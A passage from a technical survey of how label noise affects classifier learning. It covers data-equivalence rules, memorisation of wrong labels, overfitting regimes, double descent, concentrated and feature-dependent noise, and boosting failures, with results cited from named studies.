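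The law also gives the number of clean labels equivalent to a set of noisy ones. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), on the effect of data quality on language models, treats D labels with two-class noise as equivalent to D(1 − 2η)² clean labels. At 20 percent noise, 100 labels are equivalent to 36 clean ones, and at 40 percent they are equivalent to 4. The paper's argument starts from a corrected loss whose average equals the clean loss. The correction divides by 1 − 2η, which increases the variance by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)². Near the threshold, the information in a label, calculated earlier as 1 − h(η), falls in the same way and is about 0.72(1 − 2η)² bits.

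### More classes, and clean labels diluted with random ones

With K classes and uniform noise, the true class's lead over any one wrong class, as a share of the labels, is

M = 1 − η − η/(K − 1) = 1 − ηK/(K − 1),

which is 1 − 2η when K = 2. In a vote on one example, the chance that some wrong class ties or beats the true one is at most (K − 1) exp(−mM²/2), which comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each wrong class and adding up the results. The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/M². With ten classes and 40 percent noise M is 0.56, against 0.2 with two classes, so the same noise rate is much cheaper.

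Suppose a dataset has α randomly labelled examples for each clean one. Clean labels then make up 1/(1 + α) of the total, and the random ones favour no class, so M is exactly 1/(1 + α) for any number of classes. The total number of labels needed grows as (1 + α)². Only one in 1 + α of them is clean, so the number of clean labels needed grows as 1 + α.

Adding noise to a fixed clean set therefore reduces accuracy much less than replacing clean labels does. The table applies the 1/M² rule to a ten-class dataset of 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's training set. In the last column, the dataset stays at 60,000 labels and a share α/(1 + α) of them is redrawn at random.

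| Random labels per clean label, α | Share of labels wrong | Worth in clean labels if random ones are added | Worth in clean labels if random ones replace clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 82% | 5,455 | 496 |
| 50 | 88% | 1,176 | 23 |
| 100 | 89% | 594 | 6 |

The figures are rough because the rule leaves out how random variation changes with noise when there are many classes. But the two designs differ by a factor of 1 + α at the same noise rate, and most noise sweeps replace labels.

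### The test by Rolnick and colleagues

The best-known experiment that adds wrongly labelled examples to a clean dataset is by Rolnick and colleagues (2017), who kept all their clean labels and scored every network on a clean test set. For each noise level they tried four learning rates and reported the best result, which slightly inflates the reported accuracy. The results below are for the most accurate network at each of the highest noise levels.

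| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share wrong | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 100 | 89% | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10 | 82% | 101-layer residual | 85% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 5 | 83% | 18-layer residual | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. Architecture mattered a lot. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40 percent accuracy.

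They then varied the number of clean labels on MNIST and found a critical amount at each noise level. Below it the network did badly, and above it accuracy soon levelled off. To reach 90 percent accuracy, the network needed 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Scaling 2,000 by 51/11, as the law suggests, gives a prediction of 9,300 at α = 50. Rolnick and colleagues describe the growth as slightly faster than linear. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000. Dividing each total by (1 + α)² gives 182 and 196 clean-label equivalents, which agree closely for figures read from curves.

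The critical amount explains why noise often seems harmless at first. A dataset with more labels than it needs can lose many of them, in effect, before accuracy suffers. If n₀ clean labels are enough for the desired accuracy and the dataset has n labels with uniform noise, accuracy should hold up until nM² falls to n₀, which happens at about

η = (K − 1)/K · (1 − √(n₀/n)).

With ten classes and n₀ = 2,000, the threshold noise rate is 72 percent for 50,000 labels and 33 percent for 5,000. With two classes, the thresholds are 40 and 18 percent. These estimates assume that the model averages over its labels and does not memorise them.

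The same explanation fits results with uneven noise. At α = 20, Rolnick and colleagues skewed the random labels toward particular wrong classes. Accuracy on MNIST stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. With plenty of data, the right label needed only a small lead over the most common wrong one to keep accuracy near that level.

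The harm from wrong labels also depends on which images carry them. On CIFAR-10, randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, reduced accuracy only about half as much as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Randomly labelled images of static did not noticeably reduce it. The network can easily tell static from a ship, so a wrong label on static has little effect on how it classifies ships.

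Rolnick and colleagues reused the clean images for the noisy examples, which might have made learning easier because the same picture appeared many times with conflicting labels and a network could not fit them all. To check this, they started from 2,500 clean MNIST labels and drew the noisy examples either from those images or from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially the same.

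In *Supervised Classifiers for Audio Impairments with Noisy Labels*, Reddy, Cutler and Gehrke (2019) tried both designs on speech recordings with five classes: four kinds of fault, such as background noise, and no fault. A convolutional network scored 99 percent with clean labels, 89 percent at a stated error rate of 80 percent, and 83 percent with eight noisy labels added per clean one. The 80 percent is probably the share of labels redrawn, which would make about 64 percent of labels wrong. If 80 percent had been wrong, spread evenly over the other four classes, the labels would have carried no information. Because training continued until the loss converged, the two designs also used different amounts of data, so their scores do not show which is easier.

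Reddy and colleagues describe the data needed for 85 percent accuracy as growing exponentially with noise. The 1/M² law also rises steeply over the range they tested. If they redrew 20, 50 and 80 percent of the labels, they would need 1.6, 4 and 25 times as much data under this law as with clean labels.

### Effective batch size and learning rate

Rolnick and colleagues also looked at how a network averages out label noise during training. At each small training step, the computer calculates a gradient for every example in a batch, which is the change in the network's parameters that would lower the loss on that example. It then moves the parameters in the average direction. The gradients from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from clean labels consistently point toward the right answer. At α = 10, a batch of 128 contains about 12 clean labels, and at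 α = 100 it contains one or two. Rolnick and colleagues call this a reduction in the effective batch size.

They tested the idea in two ways with a small convolutional network on MNIST. Raising the batch size from 32 to 256 made the network more robust to noise. They also imitated an infinitely large batch by removing the noisy examples and training on the average loss that those examples would have produced:

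loss = −1/(1 + α) · ln p_true − α/(K(1 + α)) · Σₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and p_true is the one it gives to the true class. The second term is smallest when all classes are equally probable, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong class. With ten classes and α = 100, the loss is lowest when the true class gets a probability of 10.9 percent and each of the others gets 9.9 percent. The true class still wins, and accuracy did not fall as α increased.

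This supports the averaging explanation, because a weaker signal did no harm once the random variation was gone. It does not mean that a larger batch can replace data. The infinite-batch loss uses every clean label and behaves as if each image had unlimited noisy labels, while a large batch drawn from a small dataset still contains the same few labels.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, works in a similar way, since smaller steps spread the averaging over more batches. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate without noise was 1, but training at that rate became unstable once noise was added. Testing every noise level at the learning rate chosen for clean labels can therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost to noise.

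### How noise changes the learning curve

A learning curve plots accuracy or error against the number of training labels. If error falls as a power of the number of labels, the law predicts that noise multiplies the error by the same factor at every training set size, so the gap between the clean and noisy curves narrows as labels are added. If the noisy curve is flatter and the factor grows, extra noisy labels are worth even less than the law predicts.

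In *How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?*, Markov (2026) measured such curves for a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. He used four graphs, noise rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent, and between 5 and 1,280 labels, with 20 runs per setting. The score is macro-F1, which accounts for missed and false detections in each class and averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1. These are the scores for uniform noise on Cora, a citation graph with seven classes.

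| Training labels | Clean | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.549 | 0.442 | 0.282 |
| 640 | 0.832 | 0.738 | 0.607 |

Markov concludes that noise of 30 percent or more flattens the curve and that the gap to clean training widens with more labels. The scores support the first claim better than the second. If the error is one minus the score, 30 percent noise multiplied the error by 1.24 at 40 labels and by 1.56 at 640. At 50 percent noise, the factor rose from 1.6 to 2.3. But the difference in scores narrowed from 0.107 to 0.094 at 30 percent noise. The widening is clearest in the cross-entropy on the test set, which also penalises a loss of confidence in correct answers. On the larger citation graph, Pubmed, the factor at 30 percent noise hardly changed with more labels (1.39 and 1.37), so the flattening there is clear only at 50 percent.

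Markov compares the results with the two-class law, under which the data requirement becomes infinite at 50 percent noise. With seven classes, M is still 0.42 at that rate, which implies a need for about six times as much data as with clean labels. It is therefore not surprising that the network kept improving.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* allows a more direct check, using a pre-trained language model that answers multiple-choice questions about short messages. Trained on all 2,818 rows with clean labels, the model reached 86.9 percent accuracy. The learning curve for clean labels shows how many correctly labelled rows would have given the same accuracy as each noisy run.

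| Labels on 2,818 rows | Accuracy | Clean rows with similar accuracy | Worth of a noisy row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong, uniform | 83.5% | about 1,100 | 40% |
| 40% wrong, uniform | 78.1% | about 450 | 16% |
| 20% wrong, each to the likeliest confusion | 79.4% | about 540 | 19% |

Most of the questions had between 3 and 12 options, which puts M² at 49 to 61 percent for 20 percent uniform noise and 16 to 32 percent for 40 percent. If errors always go to one other option, M² is 36 percent at 20 percent noise. The measured values are at or below the bottom of these ranges. These measurements are rough, since each noisy result comes from a single run and two clean runs on 564 rows differed by 2.3 points. The comparison probably overstates the value of the noisy rows, because the smaller clean sets also received fewer training steps.

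A simple classifier based on word and character counts, trained on the same wrong labels, lost 19.5 points at 40 percent uniform noise, against 8.7 for the language model. It also needed 728 clean rows to match what the language model achieved with 143. That fits the idea of a critical amount, since a classifier that needs more data has fewer rows to spare. The law does not explain why the language model's noisy rows were worth less than predicted. One possible reason is that a large network can fit individual wrong labels, which then no longer average out.

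## Predicting the damage when the model memorises wrong labels

The rules for how much data a learner needs when labels are noisy assume that it averages over those labels. A large network does this only until it starts to memorise them. Its accuracy then falls even at noise rates far below the threshold at which learning collapses.

### Why the common pattern comes first

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily networks memorise by replacing the true labels with random ones and leaving the training settings unchanged. The networks fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, as described earlier, and one fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random ImageNet labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000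 training images of CIFAR-10, that is roughly 103,000 parameters. Their main CIFAR-10 network had 1.65 million, and the traditional view was that a model with enough parameters to memorise every training example would do badly on new data.

Networks learn shared patterns in real data as well as memorising individual examples. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real labels, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, whereas error rates varied much less between examples with random labels. Some real examples are easy because they fit patterns that many examples share, and the network learns those patterns first.

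The cross-entropy loss explains why the network learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Each example pushes up the score of its given label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently assigns to that label. Suppose 40 percent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong under uniform noise. Of every 100 images of the digit 3, 60 push toward "3" and only four or five push toward each other digit, so the network quickly learns to predict "3". Once it gives "3" a probability of 60 percent and every other digit about 4 percent, the pushes cancel across the class. After that, the loss can fall only if the network learns to tell individual images apart. Each mislabelled image now pushes harder than a correctly labelled one, with a strength of 0.96 against 0.40.

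*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that training has these two stages. By the end of the first stage, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and ignores the wrong labels. In the second stage, as the training loss approaches its minimum, the network still fits the correctly labelled examples but also fits some of the wrong labels, using details specific to those inputs.

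### What full memorisation costs

Arpit and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour rule the model case of memorisation. The rule stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. If the classes are well separated, that example has the same true class as the new input, and its given label is right with probability 1 − η. So

clean accuracy = 1 − η.

This holds for any pattern of wrong labels, because copying a wrong label is a mistake whichever class it names.

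The noisy accuracy depends on two labels, the copied one and the one on the test example. They match if both are right, which has probability (1 − η)². They also match if both are wrong in the same way. Both are wrong with probability η², and under uniform noise two wrong labels agree once in K − 1 times. So

noisy accuracy = (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1).

With η = 0.4 and ten classes, the clean accuracy is 0.60 and the noisy accuracy is 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 0.378. The table compares this rule with an ideal learner that always predicts the true class.

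| Noise rate η (10 classes, uniform) | Ideal, clean test | Ideal, noisy test | Memorised, clean test | Memorised, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 64.4% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 37.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20.0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 11.1% |

The two middle columns are identical. At 40 percent noise, a perfect model scores 60 percent on a noisy test set, and so does a model that has memorised all its training labels when it is tested on a clean set. The score therefore means little unless the quality of the test labels is known.

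Under pair-flip noise, two wrong labels for the same class always agree, so a memoriser's noisy accuracy is (1 − η)² + η², or 52 percent at η = 0.4. Above 50 percent noise, a memoriser has higher clean accuracy than the ideal learner of the earlier section. At 60 percent noise, the ideal learner predicts the most common label and has a clean accuracy of 0, while the memoriser copies single labels and reaches 40 percent.

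*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for noisy accuracy. It assumes that a network with enough capacity predicts label j for an input of true class i with probability Tᵢⱼ, the entry in the transition matrix. The noisy accuracy for class i is then the sum of the squared entries in row i. For the earlier uneven matrix of cats, dogs and foxes, that gives 82, 54 and 42 percent, an average of 59 percent if the classes are equally common. The clean accuracy would be 70 percent.

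To check the formula, the researchers trained a 110-layer residual network on half of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half, with the same noise in both. The measured accuracy followed the predicted curve for uniform and pair-flip noise, but fell slightly below it at some noise rates. With 70 percent uniform noise, the network's predictions for each true class also closely matched the corresponding row of the transition matrix. In that run, the network reproduced only 58 percent of its training labels, because the training procedure randomly shifted and mirrored the images, which makes single labels hard to memorise. A network can therefore reproduce the label frequencies on new images without memorising every label.

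Chen, Liao and colleagues also claim, doubtfully, that their formula perfectly fits the curve Zhang and colleagues measured as they redrew more CIFAR-10 labels. Zhang and colleagues do not say that they corrupted the test labels, and on a clean test set the predicted accuracy would be 1 − η. Both formulas give 10 percent when every label is redrawn, so the end of the curve does not show which one fits. With half the labels redrawn (η = 0.45), they give 32.5 percent for a noisy test set and 55 percent for a clean one. Both formulas also start from perfect accuracy at zero noise, but Zhang and colleagues' networks scored between 50 and 89 percent on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. The held-out test on CIFAR-10 is much better evidence for the formula.

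*Distributional Generalization* (2020) reaches the same idea without a noise matrix. It conjectures that if a classifier fits its whole training set, its predictions on new data will have the same distribution of labels as the training set within every group of inputs it can tell apart. If 30 percent of the dogs in the training set are labelled "fox", the classifier should call about 30 percent of new dogs foxes. The paper proves the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule.

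### Best and final accuracy on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes measured both stages with the MNIST network described earlier. They trained it for 200 epochs at each of six rates of uniform label noise, with ten random seeds per rate, and tested it after every epoch on 10,000 digits with clean labels.

| Noise rate η | Best clean accuracy | Average epoch of the best score | Final clean accuracy | 1 − η |
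|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 1.0 | – | – | 0.5% | 0% |

The best accuracy stays high because at that point the network has learned only the common pattern. After five epochs, its accuracy on the noisy training labels was still close to 1 − η, as expected from a model that gives the true class and ignores the wrong labels. At 80 percent noise, it gave the true class for 83 percent of the mislabelled digits. The best accuracy drops at 80 percent noise because there is too little usable data. By the 1/M² rule, 60,000 labels are equivalent to about 6,700 clean ones at 60 percent noise, but only about 740 at 80 percent. The best accuracies are slightly too high because the same test digits were used to pick the best epoch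 and to score it.

By the final epoch, the network had memorised 96 to 98 percent of the wrong labels, and its accuracy had fallen close to the line 1 − η. Memorisation reached its halfway point at epochs 18 to 23, well after accuracy peaked. At low noise the network finished five or six percentage points above the line, probably because its predictions still average over several similar digits, so a single wrong label among many right ones does less harm than in the nearest-neighbour rule. At 80 percent noise, where wrong labels surround every digit, the network lost this advantage. Checking the model after each epoch shows the drop as it happens, which is why stopping early is a common remedy.

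At 100 percent noise, accuracy is poor even in the early epochs. The common pattern in labels that are always wrong leads to inversion, so accuracy was below chance from the first epoch onwards. Memorising the labels later has the same effect. Labels redrawn from all ten classes contain no such pattern and were harder for the network to fit. After 200 epochs it had memorised 86 percent of the wrong redrawn labels, compared with 96 percent of the labels that were always wrong.

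The study also measured an "information budget", which splits the information in the network's predictions into a part about the true digit and a part about the particular wrong label each image received. On its scale, 1 is the information needed to identify a digit, and whatever the two parts leave over is uncertainty and unexplained variation between images. For a complete memoriser, the noise rate fixes both parts. At 40 percent noise they are 0.326 and 0.674, and the network ended at 0.325 and 0.627. The 0.326 is the 1.083 bits that a single noisy label carries (from the earlier table) divided by the 3.322 bits that a correct label carries. The network averaged thousands of labels early in training, but by the end its prediction for each training image held no more information about the true digit than the one label given to that image.

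To check that the second part measures memorisation, the researchers gave the test digits new wrong labels that the network had never seen. The second part stayed close to zero on these digits. On the training set, it could mostly be calculated from two simpler numbers, the network's accuracy on the correctly labelled examples and the share of wrong labels the network repeats. Its main advantage over that share is that it is zero when the network has memorised nothing, whereas the share can be above zero because a network matches some wrong labels by chance.

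### Pair-flip noise and Fashion-MNIST

Under pair-flip noise, a network often matches wrong labels by chance. When 40 percent of each digit carried the label of the next digit, the network's predictions agreed with 21 percent of the wrong labels after a single epoch. But 19.4 percent would have agreed by chance, because the network already answered "4" for some of the 3s, whether or not they were mislabelled. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by only 60 to 40, so part of the early damage comes from learning the wrong pattern instead of memorising individual labels. After correction for chance, the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by epochs 7 to 10, slightly sooner than under uniform noise (epochs 11 to 12).

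Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Memorisation was slower on this dataset at high noise. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, only one of ten runs had memorised 90 percent of them after 200 epochs. The two-stage pattern and inversion still occurred, and final accuracy was 1.6 percent when every label was wrong.

| Data and noise | Noise rates tested | Average noise rate | Accuracy lost between the best and the final epoch |
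|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform | 20 to 80% | 50% | 40.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, uniform | 20 to 80% | 50% | 35.7 points |
| MNIST, pair-flip | 10 to 40% | 25% | 18.2 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, pair-flip | 20 and 40% | 30% | 20.1 points |

In each row, memorisation lowered accuracy by between 0.67 and 0.81 points for every percentage point of noise. That fits the 1 − η rule, which does not depend on the pattern of the errors. All the runs used the same small architecture and artificial noise, so the ratio may differ for other networks and for real labelling mistakes.

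### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Fitting wrong labels is not always this harmful. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their error as the training set grows without limit.

| Type | Error with unlimited noisy data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Falls to the lowest possible error | Networks stopped early; a vote among nearest neighbours whose number grows slowly with the data |
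| Tempered | Settles above the lowest possible error but below guessing | Networks trained until they fit every label; a vote among a fixed number of neighbours |
| Catastrophic | Ends at the error of guessing, 1 − 1/K | Some models with just enough parameters to fit the training set |

The single-nearest-neighbour rule is tempered under uniform noise because its error, η, is above zero but lower than the 1 − 1/K error of random guessing when the noise is below the threshold.

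With a tempered method, adding noisy data eventually stops reducing the test error. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, with various shares of the training labels flipped. Flipping more labels raised the test error at every training set size, and as the data grew the error levelled off above zero. They also compared two networks with the same architecture on MNIST. The one trained for one epoch approached the lowest possible error as data were added, but the one trained until it fit every label did not. The rule that noise can be offset with 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data therefore holds for the first network but not the second.

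The damage also depends on the number of input features. Overfitting is benign only if each memorised wrong label affects predictions in just a tiny region around its example, which is easier to achieve when inputs have many features. For some common kernel methods (which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples), Mallinar and colleagues found that the excess error is inversely proportional to the number of features. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting mostly assume more features than training examples, which is rarely true of a large labelled dataset. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves the tempered result for inputs with yes/no features, both for the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and for a network chosen at random from those that fit them. The proof requires the number of training examples to exceed roughly the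 square of the number of features.

Training accuracy does not distinguish the types. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five methods on 4,096 examples in which one feature determined the class and 16 others were irrelevant. All five fitted practically every label, although on average 15 percent of the labels were wrong.

| Method | Extra error on new examples |
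|---|---|
| Lookup table for training inputs, majority vote for all others | 0.1 points |
| Random forest (a vote of many decision trees) | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct each other) | 6.4 points |
| Single nearest neighbour | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 points |

The extra error is the error on noisy labels above the 15 percent that no method can avoid. Copying the nearest neighbour's label should add 10 points at these noise rates. The measured increase is higher, at 12.5 points, probably because the irrelevant features sometimes make an example of the other class the nearest one.

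Nikolaou proves that every method that fits all the labels stores the same amount of information about the errors, here 0.595 bits per example. The methods differ in how much this information affects their predictions on new inputs. The lookup table uses a stored label only when an input exactly matches that training example, and the random forest dilutes the effect of each wrong label by having its trees vote. The decision tree creates a region for a single wrong label and applies that label to every input that falls inside.

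One can estimate this leakage without extra labels by training two copies of a model on separate halves of the data and comparing their predictions on new inputs. The copies will disagree more if the model depends heavily on individual labels. In tests on 15 real datasets with noisy labels, choosing the large model whose two copies disagreed least gave a gap to the best available model 60 percent smaller than choosing with an ordinary held-out set. The method fails for models too simple to learn the task. It also fails for lopsided noise, because both copies learn the same mistake and agree on it.

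### The error peak as models grow

A small network cannot fit the wrong labels, so it learns mostly the common pattern. At a certain larger size, called the interpolation threshold (unrelated to the noise threshold), the network can only just fit every label. Test error peaks around this size and falls again as the network grows further, a pattern known as double descent.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained networks of many widths on 4,000 MNIST digits and on all of CIFAR-10, and scored them on clean test labels. Test error peaked at a certain width, and the peak rose as they corrupted more labels. With the original MNIST labels the peak almost disappeared, and they attribute what was left to the few labelling errors in MNIST itself. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found on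 CIFAR-10 that corrupting 10 and then 20 percent of the labels raised the peak and moved it to larger networks, since wrong labels take more parameters to fit.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined correct and wrong labels in CIFAR-100 training sets separately. Small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and had almost zero accuracy on the wrong ones. As networks approached the interpolation threshold, they began to fit both, and their loss rose sharply near each training image, especially the mislabelled ones. A network barely large enough to fit a wrong label has few ways of doing so, and these disturb its answers on similar images. A much larger network can fit the same label with a smoother function.

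Making the network larger does not remove the damage. Umar and colleagues found that even the largest networks trained on noisy labels had higher error than networks trained on clean ones. A model that can only just fit a noisy training set is a poor choice, and a far larger one is safer but still loses accuracy by memorising wrong labels. The best size also depends on the data. Arpit and colleagues found that MNIST with added noise needed a larger network than clean MNIST, but found no such relation for random labels on CIFAR-10.

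### Flipping labels anew at each step

A wrong label harms a network partly because it stays the same in every epoch, which gives the network time to memorise it. Labels that change at random are much harder to memorise, and flipping a few on purpose can even help. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study a two-class task in which every label is correct and each input contains a weak useful signal and a strong irrelevant background. Ordinary training drives the training loss close to zero by memorising the backgrounds, but they prove that its test error stays at 24 percent or more. Flipping a small random share of the labels, chosen afresh at every step, makes the test error very small once inputs have enough dimensions.

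The flips work because they affect memorised examples most. Once the network is confident about an example, its correct label barely changes the weights, but a flipped label changes them in the opposite direction at almost full strength. With one label in ten flipped, the two effects balance when the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90 percent, so memorisation stops growing there. The useful signal is shared by all the examples, so it keeps growing until it dominates the predictions. In a simulation with 200 training examples of 2,000 dimensions, ordinary training reached a loss near zero but did poorly on test data. Training with flips kept the loss around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily.

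The proof covers a two-layer network with one particular activation function, and the flipped share must be small enough not to obscure the true labels. The method also needs more steps. Huang and colleagues tested a deeper network on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. It did better with flips than without, and the advantage grew as the pictures became noisier. The added flips limit how firmly the network can memorise any one label, right or wrong, but they do not correct labels that are already wrong.

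## Checking for noise that defeats learning below the threshold

A model can fail on a dataset whose noise rate is far below the threshold. This happens when the wrong labels are concentrated in one part of the data, when the training method cannot use the labels, or when someone deliberately chooses the errors. The average noise rate reveals none of these problems, so each needs its own check.

### Wrong labels gathered in one region

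The threshold applies separately at every input, so errors concentrated in one region can exceed it there. Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, one dog in five is a poodle, and the annotator labels every poodle "cat". Only 10 percent of the labels are wrong, far below the two-class threshold of 50 percent. But the noise rate among poodles is 100 percent, so an ideal learner calls every poodle a cat and has a clean accuracy of 90 percent. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, its clean accuracy would be 100 percent. More data does not help, because new poodles would get the same wrong label.

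The loss in accuracy can exceed the noise rate η. If the annotator labelled only 51 percent of poodles as cats, an ideal learner would still call every poodle a cat. Each wrong label takes one label from the right class and gives at most one to a rival, so it narrows the gap between them by at most two. An ideal learner can therefore lose at most 2η in accuracy, or 20 percentage points at 10 percent noise, however the errors are arranged.

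Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) tested this on real images in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*. They noticed that a convolutional network's output probabilities for a test image resemble the label frequencies among similar training images. If so, the network should fail where a nearest-neighbour vote fails, when a wrong label is the most common one among an image's neighbours. When the wrong labels are concentrated in certain regions, an image's neighbours are almost always all correctly labelled or all mislabelled, so the expected accuracy is 1 − η.

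To make concentrated noise, the researchers trained a network on clean labels and used its last hidden layer to divide each class into clusters of similar images. They then relabelled one whole cluster in each class as a single other class. With ten clusters per class, about 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and with two, about 50 percent. On MNIST, 20 percent concentrated noise cut accuracy to about 80 percent, while 20 percent scattered noise left it near 100 percent. The researchers stopped training early, so memorisation of individual labels does not explain the loss. The wrong labels covered groups of images that a network can easily separate. Errors in a group that the network cannot tell apart from the rest of its class would probably act more like scattered ones.

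### Five kinds of feature-dependent noise

Oyen and colleagues, whose tipping points appeared earlier, also compared five ways in which noise can depend on the input.

| Name | Examples most likely to get a wrong label | Wrong label they get |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All equally | Another class, in proportion to its probability for that input |
| Resampling | Those least typical of their class | The same |
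| Inverse resampling | Those most typical of their class | The same |
| GapMin | Those closest to the boundary between classes | The most probable wrong class |
| GapMax | Those farthest from the boundary | The most probable wrong class |

In a two-dimensional experiment with bell-shaped clusters, Oyen and colleagues found that GapMax lowered accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10 and 20 percent. Uniform-x was statistically indistinguishable from class-dependent noise, so which examples are mislabeled matters more than which wrong labels they get. In five dimensions, GapMax was again the most harmful at low noise rates, but the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise shrank as the number of classes grew.

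Mislabelling the clearest examples does the most harm, even though a few wrong labels can change the answer where two classes are nearly tied. The best possible rule is already wrong on almost half of those nearly tied inputs, so changing its answer there lowers accuracy only slightly. Changing the answer on unmistakable examples lowers accuracy by one percentage point for each percent of the data affected.

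The effect was smaller on photographs. Oyen and colleagues computed a short code for each CIFAR-10 image, designed to be similar for similar-looking images, and mislabelled the images whose codes were closest to another class. These are the results for MixUp with the wrong labels spread over two classes.

| Noise rate | Class-dependent | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| 40% | 86.3% | 78.3% |
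| 60% | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| 80% | 4.6% | 13.1% |

Feature-dependent noise does more damage below the threshold of 66.7 percent and less above it, because some regions of the input space pass the threshold early and others never do. But with a single wrong class and 40 percent noise, a training loss designed for noisy labels gave higher accuracy under feature-dependent noise (74.7 percent) than under class-dependent noise (57.4 percent).

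One way to check for concentrated noise is to group the inputs into clusters without using their labels, then have someone carefully relabel about 20 drawn from each cluster. If a cluster had 10 percent noise, ten or more errors out of 20 would turn up less than once in 100,000 draws, so a count that high means the cluster's noise rate is higher than 10 percent. The features for clustering should come from a model trained on other data, because a network trained on the suspect labels may have learned to group mislabeled poodles with cats.

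### A simple problem that random flips defeat

Even randomly scattered errors can ruin a method that cannot represent the right answer under noise. The best-known example is boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. The sign of the vote's total score gives the class, +1 or −1, and the score multiplied by the correct label is the margin, z. Many boosting methods choose the weights by lowering a convex loss that approaches zero as z grows. AdaBoost uses e⁻ᶻ, and LogitBoost uses a version of the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

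Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that for every loss of this kind and every noise rate between 0 and 50 percent, there is an easy dataset on which the method ends up with 50 percent accuracy. The dataset has four examples, all of class +1, each with two coordinates that serve as the simple rules. One example, at (1, 0), has a large margin. For a small number γ, a "puller" lies at (γ, 5γ) and two identical "penalisers" lie at (γ, −γ). The first coordinate is positive for all four examples, so a vote that uses only that coordinate classifies them all correctly.

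When each label is flipped with probability 10 percent, the large-margin example sometimes carries the label −1, and a large first weight makes the logistic loss on that wrong label very high. The first weight therefore stays small, and with γ = 0.01 it gives the other three examples scores near zero. Raising the second weight increases the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's, so the average loss falls even as the penalisers move to the wrong side. The minimum is at weights of about 2.3 and 18.8.

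| Example | Position | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 2.32 | Right |
| Puller | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 | Right |
| Penaliser (two copies) | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 | Wrong |

The average loss there is 0.57, compared with 0.59 for the best vote that uses only the first coordinate. Without noise, the same method would classify all four examples correctly. Neither stopping early nor capping the total weight in advance helps, although the proof for the cap uses a slightly different dataset.

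The theorem does not mean that noise ruins boosting on every dataset, because γ depends on the loss and the noise rate. Long and Servedio also tried a less artificial version, with 4,000 examples, 21 yes/no features and 10 percent noise. Before the noise was added, a majority vote of the features classified every example correctly. Over 100 such datasets, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler loss.

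### Is the loss or the model to blame?

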